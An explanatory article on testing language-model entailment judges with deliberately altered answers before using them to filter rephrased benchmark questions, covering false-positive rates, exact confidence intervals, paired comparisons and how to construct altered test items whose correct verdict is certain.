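# Testing entailment judges on altered answers before using them to filter LLM rephrasings

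## What an entailment judge does when rephrased texts are filtered

An entailment judge is a language model that takes a text, a question and an answer, and decides whether the text supports the answer. Researchers use one when another model has reworded a benchmark (a set of test questions with known answers), because some of the new versions may have lost a fact. They use the judge's decisions to choose which items to keep, so its mistakes affect every score computed from the remaining items.

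### Why researchers reword benchmarks

Most benchmarks word each question only one way, usually tidily and formally, so a model's score may not hold for the way people actually write. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered popular benchmarks with typos, stray spaces, padding and paraphrases, and saw average performance fall by as much as 21%. Paraphrasing alone had a much smaller effect, lowering scores by about 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and roughly a point or less for the open models, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models did worse on paraphrased questions, but their ranking largely held.

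Questions are also rephrased to test for memorisation. A model that saw the public wording in training should do better on it than on a new wording of the same problem. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested for this with two new forms of each question that kept its numbers, facts and answer. The method detects only part of the effect. When Opoku and Banahene deliberately leaked items into the training of four models, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen.

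Both uses require a rewrite that doesn't change the task. Romanou and colleagues say a rewording preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. If a rewrite drops the fact a question asks about, the tested model cannot find the answer in the text it receives. The scorer marks the model wrong, and the researcher attributes the lower score to the new wording.

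Rephrasings that change a question's meaning can greatly lower a model's measured accuracy. In *InfiniteScienceGym*, Bentham and Srikumar (2026) had three models rewrite stiff template questions about simulated research data as a scientist might ask them, then checked 50 of the questions by hand. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B had kept the meaning in 96% of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B in only 62%. One of Gemma's rewrites changed a filter for pH values of 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0 into a range from 4.0 to 6.0. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 43.7% of the template questions correctly, 41.9% in GPT-OSS's wording and 27.8% in Gemma's. Anyone who compared the templates with only Gemma's versions would have wrongly concluded that natural phrasing makes Claude much less accurate.

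*RePro* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) found the same issue in mathematics, where three earlier rewriting methods left between 5% and 20% of items without a correct reference answer. Some of those methods deliberately change the numbers in a problem, so these figures are not failure rates for plain rephrasing, but they do suggest that rewriters need checking.

### From persona to score

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato et al., EMNLP 2025) includes such a check in the middle of its pipeline. The paper tests whether models do worse when the input departs from standard written English.

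The researchers start with personas, which are one-to-three-sentence descriptions of invented writers. They pair each of 100 base characters (such as a restaurateur who dislikes graffiti or a taxi driver switching to an electric vehicle) with each of twelve attributes of age, education, native language, or gender and sexual identity, which makes 1,200 personas. A language model then rewrites the benchmark's texts in each persona's voice. They instruct it to keep the key information, add nothing, and refuse if it cannot do the rewrite. They also have the model rewrite everything in Standard American English, to separate the effect of a persona's style from the effect of poor rewriting.

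The entailment judge then receives the rewritten text, a question and the benchmark's correct answer. It outputs 1 if it judges that the text entails the answer and 0 if not. Ten models, including the two also used for rewriting and judging, then answer the questions that pass, and the researchers compare the models' scores across the original, standard and persona versions.

The judge checks only whether the rephrased text supports one answer. Its input does not include the original text, so it does not compare the meaning of the two versions. A rephrasing can garble half the story and still pass if it preserves the fact in question. By contrast, the human annotators in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compare two wordings and decide whether they ask exactly the same thing.

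A rewrite that Truong and colleagues print in full shows that whether a rewrite preserves the answer depends on the question. The original passage, from CoQA, a benchmark of short-answer questions about passages, is about a neighbour who keeps bringing soup. The question is which phrase the narrator learns first. The rewrite keeps the answer, "thank you", so the tested model made a real mistake when it answered "ni hao". But the rewrite also changes "last October" to "a while back" and Shanghai to China. If the question had been when the neighbour's daughter bought her house, the rewrite would have made it unanswerable.

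For this reason, the judge accepts or rejects each combination of text, question and answer, not the text alone. Truong and colleagues nevertheless filter whole texts, keeping a text if the judge accepts at least 75% of its questions. CoQA passages come with 10 to 25 questions, so a text with 20 questions can be kept even if five of them fail. They also tried keeping only the individual questions that passed, and found no meaningful difference in their results.

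### Entailed, contradicted, unmentioned

A text entails an answer to a question if a reader who accepts the text must also accept that the answer is right. The usual definition in language processing, which *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) traces to Dagan and colleagues, is a little looser, requiring only that a typical person would infer from the text that the statement is true. The annotation guidelines reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) allow very probable inferences and common background knowledge, such as that the president of a country is one of its citizens. The stricter definition also needs some background knowledge, if only that "forty-three" and "43" are the same number. Neither definition allows an answer that goes beyond the text in any part.

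From here on, the example is an invented passage. Its people and places do not exist, so a judge can rely only on the text.

> Ruth Calder ran the ferry at Dunmorrow. On 4 March 1962, after the bridge gave way, she took 43 people across the river to Tolby in a single night. Her brother Owen owned the boat but stayed at home with a fever.

**Question:** How many people did Ruth Calder take across the river?
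**Answer:** 43

Here is a good rephrasing:

> The bridge had gone, this was the 4th of March 1962, and it was Ruth Calder, her that ran the Dunmorrow ferry, who got forty-three folk over the river to Tolby, all in the one night. It was her brother Owen's boat, only he was at home with a fever.

The voice has changed completely and the answer is still there. Now a bad one:

> When the bridge went, back in March 1962, Ruth Calder off the Dunmorrow ferry was up all night getting dozens of people over the river to Tolby. Her brother Owen had the boat, but he was at home with a fever.

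A tested model that answers "dozens" has read the bad version correctly but will be marked wrong, because "dozens" could mean 30 or 60. A hurried reader would pass this version because it reads well, fits the original and contains nothing false. It still entails "Tolby" as the answer to where the people went, but no longer entails "4 March" as the answer to when they went.

This bad rephrasing omits the answer, 43, so the text neither supports it nor rules it out. If the rewriter had mistakenly written "thirty-four folk", the text would contradict the answer. Researchers in the field usually label these cases separately and call the omission "neutral", as in *Max-Cosine Matching Based Neural Models for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2017). The judge in Truong and colleagues' pipeline has no neutral label and should return 0 for both. An omission is probably harder to catch than a contradiction,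 because the text contains no number that conflicts with the answer.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

The text either entails the answer or does not, and the judge either accepts it or does not. "Positive" here always means the judge accepted it.

| | Judge returns 1 (keep) | Judge returns 0 (drop) |
|---|---|---|
| **Text entails the answer** | True positive: a good item stays | False negative: a good item is lost |
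| **Text does not entail the answer** | False positive: an unanswerable item stays | True negative: a bad item goes |

Each row gives one error rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-entailed answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of entailed answers that it rejects:

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

FNR = false negatives / (false negatives + true positives)

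Some papers report the complements of these rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR). The invalid share, which is the share of bad items in the finished benchmark, differs from the FPR because it also depends on how many rewrites were bad before filtering. If the rewriter never makes a mistake, the invalid share is zero even when the judge's FPR is 30%.

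The two errors cause different problems. A false positive keeps a question that the tested model cannot answer from the text, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the model. The score drops more on short-answer questions such as the ferry one, where the model will nearly always lose the mark, than on questions with four options, where it can still guess right a quarter of the time.

A small share of such items can produce a result that looks like a finding. Truong and colleagues report that Qwen-3-32b's accuracy on CosmosQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was 0.78 with the best-performing personas and 0.73 with the worst. Suppose style had no effect on the model's accuracy, the best personas' rewrites were all sound, and the model guessed at random whenever the text lacked the answer. Unanswerable items would then need to make up only about 9% of the worst personas' questions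 to create the whole gap, since 0.05 / (0.78 − 0.25) ≈ 0.09. There is no sign that this happened, but the calculation shows how good the filter has to be.

A false negative discards a sound question. At best this only wastes data, and more rewrites are easy to generate. It does more harm when the losses follow a pattern. For instance, if the judge tends to reject rambling or ungrammatical rewrites, it may remove the ones that tested models find hard. Truong and colleagues partly correct for this by reweighting the remaining items so that easy and hard questions count in their original proportions.

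They also picked judges with a low false positive rate, accepting that some good rewrites would be discarded, and they argue that the performance drops they report are therefore a lower bound on the true effect of style. For false negatives, the argument is reasonable if the discarded rewrites are harder than average. If the judge discards good rewrites at random, the estimate gets noisier but not biased. The argument also requires almost no false positives, since each one makes the measured drop bigger.

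### Why a judge's errors stay hidden

In ordinary use, the researcher can't see any of the four cells in the table. They see only a column of ones and zeros, and they learn very little about the judge's accuracy by counting how many items survived. Suppose 800 of 1,000 rewrites entail their answers. A careful judge might accept 784 of the good rewrites and 16 of the bad ones, keeping 800 in total. A useless judge that accepts 80% of items regardless of content would also keep 800, made up of 640 good rewrites and 160 bad ones. The two judges have the same acceptance rate, but the careful one has an FPR of 8% and the useless one an FPR of 80%. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, whose acceptance rate is 100% however many rewrites entail their answers.

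Reading some of the output helps to a limited extent. Truong and colleagues manually checked 60 examples per benchmark, chosen from those where performance had changed most. This is a sensible way to find severe errors, but it cannot give an error rate. Asking the judge for its reasons does not ensure that it rejects bad rewrites either. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), one judge approved a rewrite that had changed "often" to "always", even though its explanation mentioned the change. Strict checks can also mislead. The automated checks in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) rejected all 28 whole-paper rewrites in a pilot, but the study includes no estimate of how many of the rewriter's own errors the checks miss.

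Filling in the table requires knowing the correct verdicts in advance. People can label a sample of rewrites, but this is slow. A faster way is to keep the text unchanged and make the answer wrong. If the judge gets the ferry passage with the answer "34" instead of "43", the only correct verdict is 0. Truong and colleagues did this with 77 CoQA answers, altered by hand in four ways. The models they tested as judges had false-positive rates from zero to 35%.

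## The test on 77 hand-altered answers

Truong and colleagues describe their test of candidate judges in half a page of an appendix. They took the 77 answers from CoQA's validation set, the part of the benchmark meant for checking models during development, and tested eight models on the altered versions.

The sample is small, covering about 1% of the validation set, which has 7,983 question-answer pairs according to *ChainCQG* (2021), a paper on generating questions from the same data. The answers are also short. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports an average of 2.7 words. Over the whole dataset, 28.7% of answers are named entities such as people and places, 9.8% are numbers, 11.1% are "yes" and 8.7% are "no". Truong and colleagues do not describe how they chose the 77 answers, but if the mix was the same, about 15 would be yes-or-no answers,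 22 would be names and seven or eight would be numbers.

Short answers are probably easier to judge. When the whole answer is "34", the judge has only one thing to check, while a wrong number in a 30-word answer is surrounded by correct text.

### Four ways to make an answer wrong

Truong and colleagues used four kinds of alteration. Here is each of them applied to the passage about Ruth Calder's ferry:

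| Alteration | Question | Correct answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | Did Owen stay at home? | Yes | No |
| Statement negation | What did Owen do that night? | Stayed at home | Didn't stay at home |
| Modification | How many people did Ruth Calder take across the river? | 43 | 34 |
| Switch | Who ran the ferry? | Ruth Calder | Owen Calder |
| Switch (other half) | Who owned the boat? | Owen Calder | Ruth Calder |

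Simple negation means adding "not" somewhere in the answer or changing "yes" to "no". Statement negation turns a statement into its opposite. The paper's example changes "went to the park" to "didn't go to the park". The two categories overlap, since adding "not" to "stayed at home" also produces the opposite statement. Presumably simple negation was for yes-or-no answers and bare phrases, and statement negation was for answers with a verb.

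Modification, the broadest category, covers changes to details such as numbers, places and actions. It can produce easy or hard items. Suppose the question is where the people went, and the correct answer is "Tolby". A tester could change this to "Leeds", which isn't in the passage, or to "Dunmorrow", which is. A judge that only looked for the answer's words in the passage would correctly reject "Leeds" but wrongly accept "Dunmorrow".

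A switch always produces the harder kind of altered answer. The tester swaps the names or dates in two answers that belong to the same passage, so the altered answer is usually something the passage mentions. To reject it, the judge has to work out who did what. One switch can also produce two altered answers, which affects how much information the 77 answers carry.

### The prompt

The judge's brief instructions describe the model as a helpful assistant that determines whether the text entails "the correct answer to the given question". The prompt contains no worked examples and no definition of entailment.

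The phrase "the correct answer" is accurate when the judge filters rephrasings, because there the answer comes from the benchmark, but it is false in the test, where the answers were altered. If Truong and colleagues used the same wording for both, as seems likely, they told each model that "34" was the correct answer and then counted agreement as an error. Some of the errors may therefore reflect deference to the prompt more than poor reading. A second run with "the proposed answer" instead would have shown how many.

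The prompt also leaves out the earlier turns of the conversation. CoQA questions come in sequences, and later ones often make no sense alone. Reddy and colleagues examined 150 questions from the validation set and found that only 30.5% did not refer back to anything. Another 49.7% contained a word such as "he" or "it" that pointed to an earlier turn, and 19.8% depended on an earlier turn without containing such a word.

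One of their examples shows how this could spoil a test item. The passage is about an election for governor of Virginia, and mentions that one candidate will concede defeat in Richmond. The first question asks what the candidates are running for, and the second is just "Where?" The correct answer is "Virginia". Suppose a tester changed it to "Richmond". A judge given "Where?" without the first question could reasonably accept that answer, and the tester would record a false positive. Truong and colleagues may have avoided such questions or included the earlier turns in the prompt, but they mention neither.

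### Results

The first three columns below reproduce the published table. Truong and colleagues report only the rates, so the error counts are inferred, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

| Judge | FPR | FNR | Errors out of 77 (inferred) | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0–4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17b-16e-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.3–9.1% |
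| Qwen3-8b | 0.03 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.3–9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72b-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.8–11.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 4 | 1.4–12.8% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 0.13 | 0.00 | 10 | 6.4–22.6% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.00 | 15 | 11.3–30.1% |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 0.35 | 0.00 | 27 | 24.5–46.8% |

Inferring the error counts from the rates is fairly safe. With 77 answers, each error adds 1.3 percentage points, so at most one count fits a rate rounded to two decimals. For example, nine errors give 0.12, ten give 0.13 and eleven give 0.14. This assumes that every model gave one usable verdict on each answer.

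All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is a poor guide to which judge to use now. It is still useful as an example of how to read such a test.

Within each model family, the larger model made fewer errors, but this did not always hold across families. (The number in most of the models' names is the size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.) The difference within a family was clearest for Gemma 3, where the 27-billion version made ten errors and the 1-billion version made 27. Qwen3-8b made two errors, fewer than Gemma-3-27b and the same number as Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total. Llama-3-8b, which is the same size as Qwen3-8b, made 15.

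Release date doesn't explain the order either, since Gemma 3 came out after Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 but did worse than both. The Qwen3 models' ability to write out their reasoning before answering may be one factor. Truong and colleagues do not report whether they switched this on, so the table does not show whether the Qwen3 models are better or did well because they reasoned before answering.

All eight models had an FNR of 0.00, so that column can't help anyone choose among them. On these figures, they differ only in how many wrong answers they accepted. A model that accepted every answer would also score 0.00, but none of the eight did that. Even Gemma-3-1b rejected 50 of the 77 wrong answers while apparently accepting every correct one.

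### How much zero errors out of 77 can establish

Qwen3-32b's score of zero does not mean that its true FPR is zero. If a judge wrongly accepts a share *p* of altered answers in the long run, and the test items are independent, its chance of getting through all 77 without an error is

(1 − *p*)^77

A judge with a true rate of 2% has a 21% chance of a perfect score, and one with a true rate of 3% still has about a 10% chance. The chance drops to 2.5% when *p* reaches 1 − 0.025^(1/77), which is 4.7%. That is the upper limit of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided 95% limit, for someone who only cares how high the rate could be, is 3.8%. A judge with no errors on this test might therefore still accept 47 of every 1,000 bad rewrites, even if bad rewrites were no harder to catch than altered answers.

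The other intervals in the table are calculated the same way. For Gemma-3-27b, the lower limit of 6.4% is the true error rate at which ten or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit of 22.6% is the rate at which ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

The more familiar error bar, the measured rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here. The standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. For Qwen3-32b, this method would give an FPR of 0%, plus or minus zero. For Qwen3-8b, which made two errors, the interval would run from about −1% to 6%, but a rate can't be negative, and the exact interval extends to 9.1%.

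Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% error bars contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for these data. The Wilson interval has an upper limit of 4.8% for Qwen3-32b and runs from 7.2% to 22.3% for Gemma-3-27b.

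A more serious problem is that the 77 answers may not be independent. CoQA's validation set has about 16 questions per passage, and a judge that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. The 77 answers could have come from anywhere between about five passages and nearly 77. The switches must have drawn at least two answers from the same passage, but Truong and colleagues don't otherwise indicate how many passages the test covered.

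This dependence makes the real uncertainty larger. If the 77 answers carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, zero errors would be compatible with a true FPR of up to 11.6%. A standard correction widens error bars for clustered questions, but it cannot help when a judge has made no errors, because every term in it is then zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the correction gave unreliable intervals on small samples even when there were errors, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters gave reliable ones.

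All of these intervals also treat the test as a random sample. Truong and colleagues altered the answers by hand, and in two of the four categories they were trying to confuse the models. The intervals describe what might happen if the same people altered more answers in the same way. Another team that made harder alterations could get higher rates from the same judges.

Truong and colleagues report that all their models generated text at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output partly random. Chance may therefore also affect the verdicts, since a judge could accept a borderline item on one run and reject it on the next. The researchers could have separated consistent mistakes from chance ones by using a temperature of zero or running each item several times.

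### Comparing the judges item by item

The intervals for the first five judges overlap heavily, but overlap is a crude way to compare models that judged the same answers. The McNemar test, a paired comparison, is more sensitive. It uses only the answers that one judge got right and the other got wrong. If the two judges are equally accurate, each of these answers is as likely to count against one as the other, like a coin toss. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes an exact version that uses the coin-toss probabilities directly.

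Normally the test requires each judge's verdict on each item, which Truong and colleagues do not publish. Qwen3-32b's perfect score gets around this. It rejected all 77 altered answers, so whenever another judge accepted one, the two differed, and always to the other judge's disadvantage. A judge with *k* errors is in the position of a coin that came up tails *k* times in a row. The two-sided p-value, meaning the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the judges were equally good, is

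2 × (1/2)^*k*

Two errors give a p-value of 0.50, three give 0.25, four give 0.125, five give 0.063 and six give 0.031. A judge therefore needs at least six errors for the exact test to distinguish it from Qwen3-32b at the conventional 5% threshold. Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-8b, Qwen2.5-72b and Phi-4 all have fewer, so the test cannot separate the top five.

Fagerland and colleagues argue that the exact test is too cautious. In their calculations, its false-alarm rate never rose much above 3%, although the threshold allowed 5%. They prefer the mid-p test, a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios they tried. When a judge is compared with Qwen3-32b, the mid-p test halves the p-value, so five errors would be enough for a significant difference. Phi-4 has four errors and a p-value of 0.063, so the test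 still cannot distinguish between the top five judges.

The judges may still differ in quality. Phi-4's true FPR could be above 10% and Qwen3-32b's below 1%, and a test of this size would often miss the gap. Choosing Qwen3-32b from this list is reasonable, but there is little evidence that Qwen3-8b would be worse, and it is a quarter of the size and presumably costs much less to run.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the bottom three models' results. Gemma-3-27b's ten errors give a p-value of 0.002 against Qwen3-32b, and the other two models' p-values are far smaller. Comparing seven models with Qwen3-32b raises the chance that one looks worse by luck, but multiplying Gemma-3-27b's p-value by seven to correct for this still gives only 0.014.

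Comparisons that leave out Qwen3-32b depend on which answers each judge got wrong, but the error totals limit the possible p-values. Qwen3-8b made two errors and Gemma-3-27b made ten. If both of Qwen3-8b's errors were among Gemma's ten, the judges differed on eight answers, Gemma was wrong on all eight, and the exact p-value is 0.008. If they had no errors in common, they differed on twelve answers, Gemma was wrong on ten of them, and the p-value is 0.039. The difference is significant in either case. The same is true of Llama-4-Scout compared with Gemma, since Llama-4-Scout also made two errors.

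The difference between Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27b may or may not be statistically significant, depending on how many errors they share. If Gemma also made all four of Phi-4's errors, then Gemma alone misjudged six answers, Phi-4 alone misjudged none, and the p-value is 0.031. If Gemma made only three of those four errors, the split is seven to one and the p-value is 0.070. If they shared no errors, the p-value is 0.18. Finding out which p-value is correct would require both judges' verdicts on each of the 77 answers.

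### What Truong and colleagues leave out

The biggest omission is a breakdown of the results by kind of alteration. Gemma-3-27b's ten errors might be spread evenly, or they might all be on switches. If the 77 answers were divided about equally, there were roughly 19 of each kind, and ten errors on switches alone would mean an FPR above 50% for switches and zero for everything else. The published rate of 0.13 would be the same either way. The difference matters a great deal to a researcher whose rewriting model tends to mix up characters but seldom drops a "not".

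Even Qwen3-32b's perfect score is weak evidence about any single kind of alteration. Zero errors out of 19 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 17.6%, and the 77 answers may not have been divided equally among the kinds. If only eight were switches, for example, the limit for switches would be 37%.

Truong and colleagues also do not report how many unaltered answers they used to calculate the FNR. The 77 altered answers don't count towards it, since all of them are meant to be wrong. If the models also judged the 77 originals, zero rejections would allow a true FNR of up to 4.7%. If they judged only 20 correct answers, it could be as high as 16.8%. With more than 200 correct answers, the models could have wrongly rejected one and the FNR would still round down to the printed 0.00.

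Truong and colleagues write that they altered answers in the CoQA validation set, which suggests that the judges read the original passages but does not rule out rephrased ones. If the passages were the originals, the judges were tested on tidy published prose and then used to filter text in the voices of 1,200 personas, some of it misspelled or rambling. An FNR of zero would then be little more than we should expect, because the originals have no unusual wording to confuse a judge. The FNR may be higher on the rephrasings. The FPR may change too, though it is harder to guess in which direction.

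The researchers used the same judges to filter two other benchmarks, CosmosQA and DS-1000, but report no such test on either. CosmosQA's answers are common-sense inferences that the text often leaves unstated. DS-1000 is a set of data-science problems whose answers are Python code. It isn't obvious what it means for a problem description to entail code, and a judge's performance on two-word facts about a story does little to predict how it will judge code.

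Other researchers would struggle to fill these gaps from the published material. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) answer "no" when asked whether they used or created artifacts such as code, datasets or models. They then list the three benchmarks they used, so the answer can't be quite literal, but it gives little reason to think they released the test set. They also answer "no" to using human annotators, so they presumably altered the 77 answers themselves. They do not mention a second person checking that every altered answer was wrong. With so few items, a mistake in the altered answers could change the ranking. If two of the 77 were defensible, a judge could lose its perfect score by correctly accepting them.

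Gemma-3-27b came sixth of the eight judges but still became one of the two used in the pipeline, so the ranking did not determine the choice. On the real rewrites, it was less likely than Qwen3-32b to accept an item.

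## How to build altered answers whose correct verdict is certain

When a judge accepts an altered answer, the tester records a false positive. That is fair only if the text really doesn't entail the answer, and careless alterations can leave it entailed. If a share *d* of the altered answers are faulty in this way, a good judge should accept them, and the measured rate becomes

measured FPR = (1 − *d*) × true FPR + *d* × (1 − FNR)

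Suppose 5% of the items are faulty and the judges never reject a right answer. A judge with a true FPR of 35% would then have a measured FPR of 38%, which hardly matters. But a judge with a true FPR of 1% would have a measured FPR of 6%, and faulty items would cause about five in six of its recorded errors.

### Alterations that leave the answer right

A replacement can be vaguer than the original answer and still be right. If the question is where Ruth Calder took the people, the original answer is "Tolby", but the passage also entails "the far side of the river". Replacing a city with its country can also leave the answer right. In the CoQA story about the neighbour who brings soup, her daughter is in Shanghai, so changing "Shanghai" to "China" produces another right answer.

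An altered number makes a bad test item if it could pass for a rounded version of the original. If the passage gives 43, some readers would accept "40" as a round figure, so the correct verdict is uncertain. "34" is safe because it is clearly wrong, and "more than 40" is safe because the passage entails it. *VeRA* (2026), which checks whether a judge can tell a program's answers to reasoning problems from wrong ones, shifts whole-number answers by any non-zero amount but changes other numbers in proportion to their size. A similar rule makes sense for prose, since 43 and 44 passengers are different answers, but few people would call "1.3 million" wrong if the text gave 1.31 million.

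Swapping names reliably makes an answer wrong only if the question fits one person. If Ruth ran a ferry and Owen owned the boat, swapping their names makes the answer to "Who ran the ferry?" wrong, but not the answer to "Whose ferry was it?", because either name is defensible there.

A less obvious problem is the scope of an inserted "not", meaning how much of the sentence it denies. Suppose the question is whether anyone in the family crossed the river, and the answer reads "One of the Calders crossed the river." Adding "not" gives "One of the Calders did not cross the river." The tester meant to deny that any Calder crossed, but the sentence more naturally means that one of them stayed behind, which is true of Owen.

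Software that inserts negations often gets their scope wrong. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks, producing 126,756 pairs. A checking model rejected 17.1% of the pairs. It found the negation ambiguous in 5.1% and its scope wrong in 16.9%, with some pairs having both problems. "Never" accounted for 84% of the scope failures because it adds a meaning about time, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

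People find scope hard to judge too. Three of the researchers checked 240 of the altered questions and all agreed about scope in 77% of cases, compared with about 99% for grammar and for ambiguity. Altered answers raise the same difficulty. A tester can avoid most of it by negating the main verb with a plain "not" and skipping any answer that contains "some", "all", "one of" or "because".

### Building an item

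The following procedure guards against these failures:

1. Confirm that the text entails the original answer, and mark the words that support it.
2. Change one thing in the answer.
3. Check that the old and new answers cannot both be right.
4. Record the kind of alteration and exactly what changed.
5. Add the unaltered answer and a harmlessly edited one as controls.
6. Repeat the test on rephrased texts.

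The procedure starts by checking that the text entails the original answer. If it does, and the new answer is incompatible with the original one, the text rules out the new answer and the correct verdict must be 0. If it doesn't, the new answer may be correct. The bad rephrasing of the ferry story has "dozens of people" where the original has 43. A tester who trusted the benchmark's answer and altered "43" to "dozens" would have produced an answer that the rephrasing entails, so 0 would be the wrong verdict.

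A benchmark's own labels may not be enough to establish entailment. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test for search systems from claims and the documents that were supposed to support them. They had Llama 3.3 70B look for the exact words in each document that supported the claim. It found none for 35.9% of the 116,842 links between claims and documents. The model probably missed the supporting words in some of these cases, but the researchers dropped them all, which is sensible when plenty of links remain.

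If an altered answer contains only one change, it is clear which change a judge missed. If the answer is "43 people, to Tolby", the altered version should be "34 people, to Tolby" and not "34 people, to Leeds". *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of models that judge AI research agents, follows this rule with longer texts. A model plants one fault at one chosen place and leaves everything else unchanged. Two annotators then confirm that the fault is in the new version, that it wasn't in the old one, and that nothing else important broke. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

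Checking whether two answers can both be right is harder to automate. Abrishamchian and colleagues had Llama write a negated version of each claim, then asked it in a separate call whether the original and the negation could both be true. If it answered yes, Llama tried again, up to three times. But Gemma 4 31B, given the same question, agreed with Llama only about 53% of the time (kappa 0.05). The researchers published the verdicts as labels and did not filter on them. Two people examined a sample of 120 pairs, and one judged 90% of the negations to be genuine contradictions while the other judged 78% to be.

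One of their published examples shows the difficulty. The original document says that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal", and the edited document says that it "often remains elevated". Both could be true if the count stays high for a few weeks after an infection and then falls.

Short answers to a specific question are easier to judge. The tester can ask whether both answers could be correct for the same question about the same text. "Tolby" and "the far side of the river" could both be correct, but "43" and "34" could not. If the verdict on an item needs an argument, it is better to drop the item.

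This check admits only answers that the text contradicts, so it excludes those that the text neither entails nor contradicts. For example, the ferry passage doesn't entail "43 people, most of them children", although that answer is compatible with "43". To verify an item like this, the tester has to imagine a situation in which every sentence of the text is true and the answer is false. Here that is easy, since all 43 passengers could have been adults. A test should include some answers of this kind, because a rephrasing can lose a fact without contradicting it.

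### Alterations that never happened

Some answers may contain nothing that an automatic rule can alter. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) studied how a language model responds when somebody tampers with the documents it has retrieved. Its three rules swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations. When set to alter three passages, the number rule altered all three in only 6% of trials, since many passages contained no number. The name rule altered all three in 29% of trials and the negation rule in 37%.

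Fasolino had previously ranked the rules by how often they misled the model, but withdrew the ranking because some rules had resulted in more tampering than others. An earlier version of the experiment also had a rounding error that put one altered passage into every trial, including the baseline, which was meant to have none. In the new version, Fasolino logged every edit. Nothing had changed in 418 of the 1,323 trials, so these served as a control. The model went from a right answer to a wrong one in 0.4% of them, compared with 35.7% of trials when one passage had changed and 72% when three had.

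A skipped edit does more damage in a test of entailment judges because it leaves a right answer labeled "wrong". Fasolino's number rule failed 59% of the time even when it had to alter only one passage. If 59% of the edits in a set of altered answers were skipped, a perfect judge would appear to have an FPR of 59%. Number edits should fail less often on short answers known to contain a number than on whole passages, but a rule that searches for digits will still miss "forty-three".

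Records also let the tester report a separate error rate for each kind of alteration. Abrishamchian and colleagues label their alterations with six types, such as quantitative inversion and antonym substitution. Separate rates require more altered answers. Even if a judge makes no errors, it takes 72 altered answers to bring the whole exact 95% interval for its FPR below 5%, so a test with four kinds of alteration needs about 288 to show this for each kind.

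### Controls

Unaltered answers measure how often the judge rejects a correct answer, but they are a weak control when they match the passage word for word. A program that only searched the passage for the answer would pass the test by accepting "43" and rejecting the altered "34". It would still fail as a filter, because it would reject "43" whenever a rephrasing used "forty-three" instead.

The tester can detect such a judge by making harmless edits to the answer. Changing "43" to "forty-three" or "4 March 1962" to "the fourth of March 1962" leaves the correct verdict at 1. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges with changes that should reverse the verdict and changes that should not.

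Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, go a step further and subtract one reaction from the other. Their judge compares research proposals. For each of 20 cases, they planted a subtle flaw in one field of a proposal, and separately rewrote the same field in a similar style without damaging it. They did this for three different fields. Their measure is

P(judge prefers the original to the flawed version) − P(judge prefers the original to the harmless rewrite)

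If the judge merely disliked edited text, the two terms would be about equal and their difference near zero. The difference averaged 0.62. The judge called a tie in all 120 comparisons with harmless rewrites, so the subtraction changed nothing, but those comparisons were needed to establish that.

The equivalent for an entailment judge is the share of altered answers it rejects minus the share of harmlessly edited answers it rejects. A judge that rejects 95% of the altered answers and 30% of the harmlessly edited ones scores 65 points. The string-searching program rejects both "34" and "forty-three", so it scores zero. Testers should still publish the two shares separately, because judges with very different rates of false positives and false negatives can get the same score.

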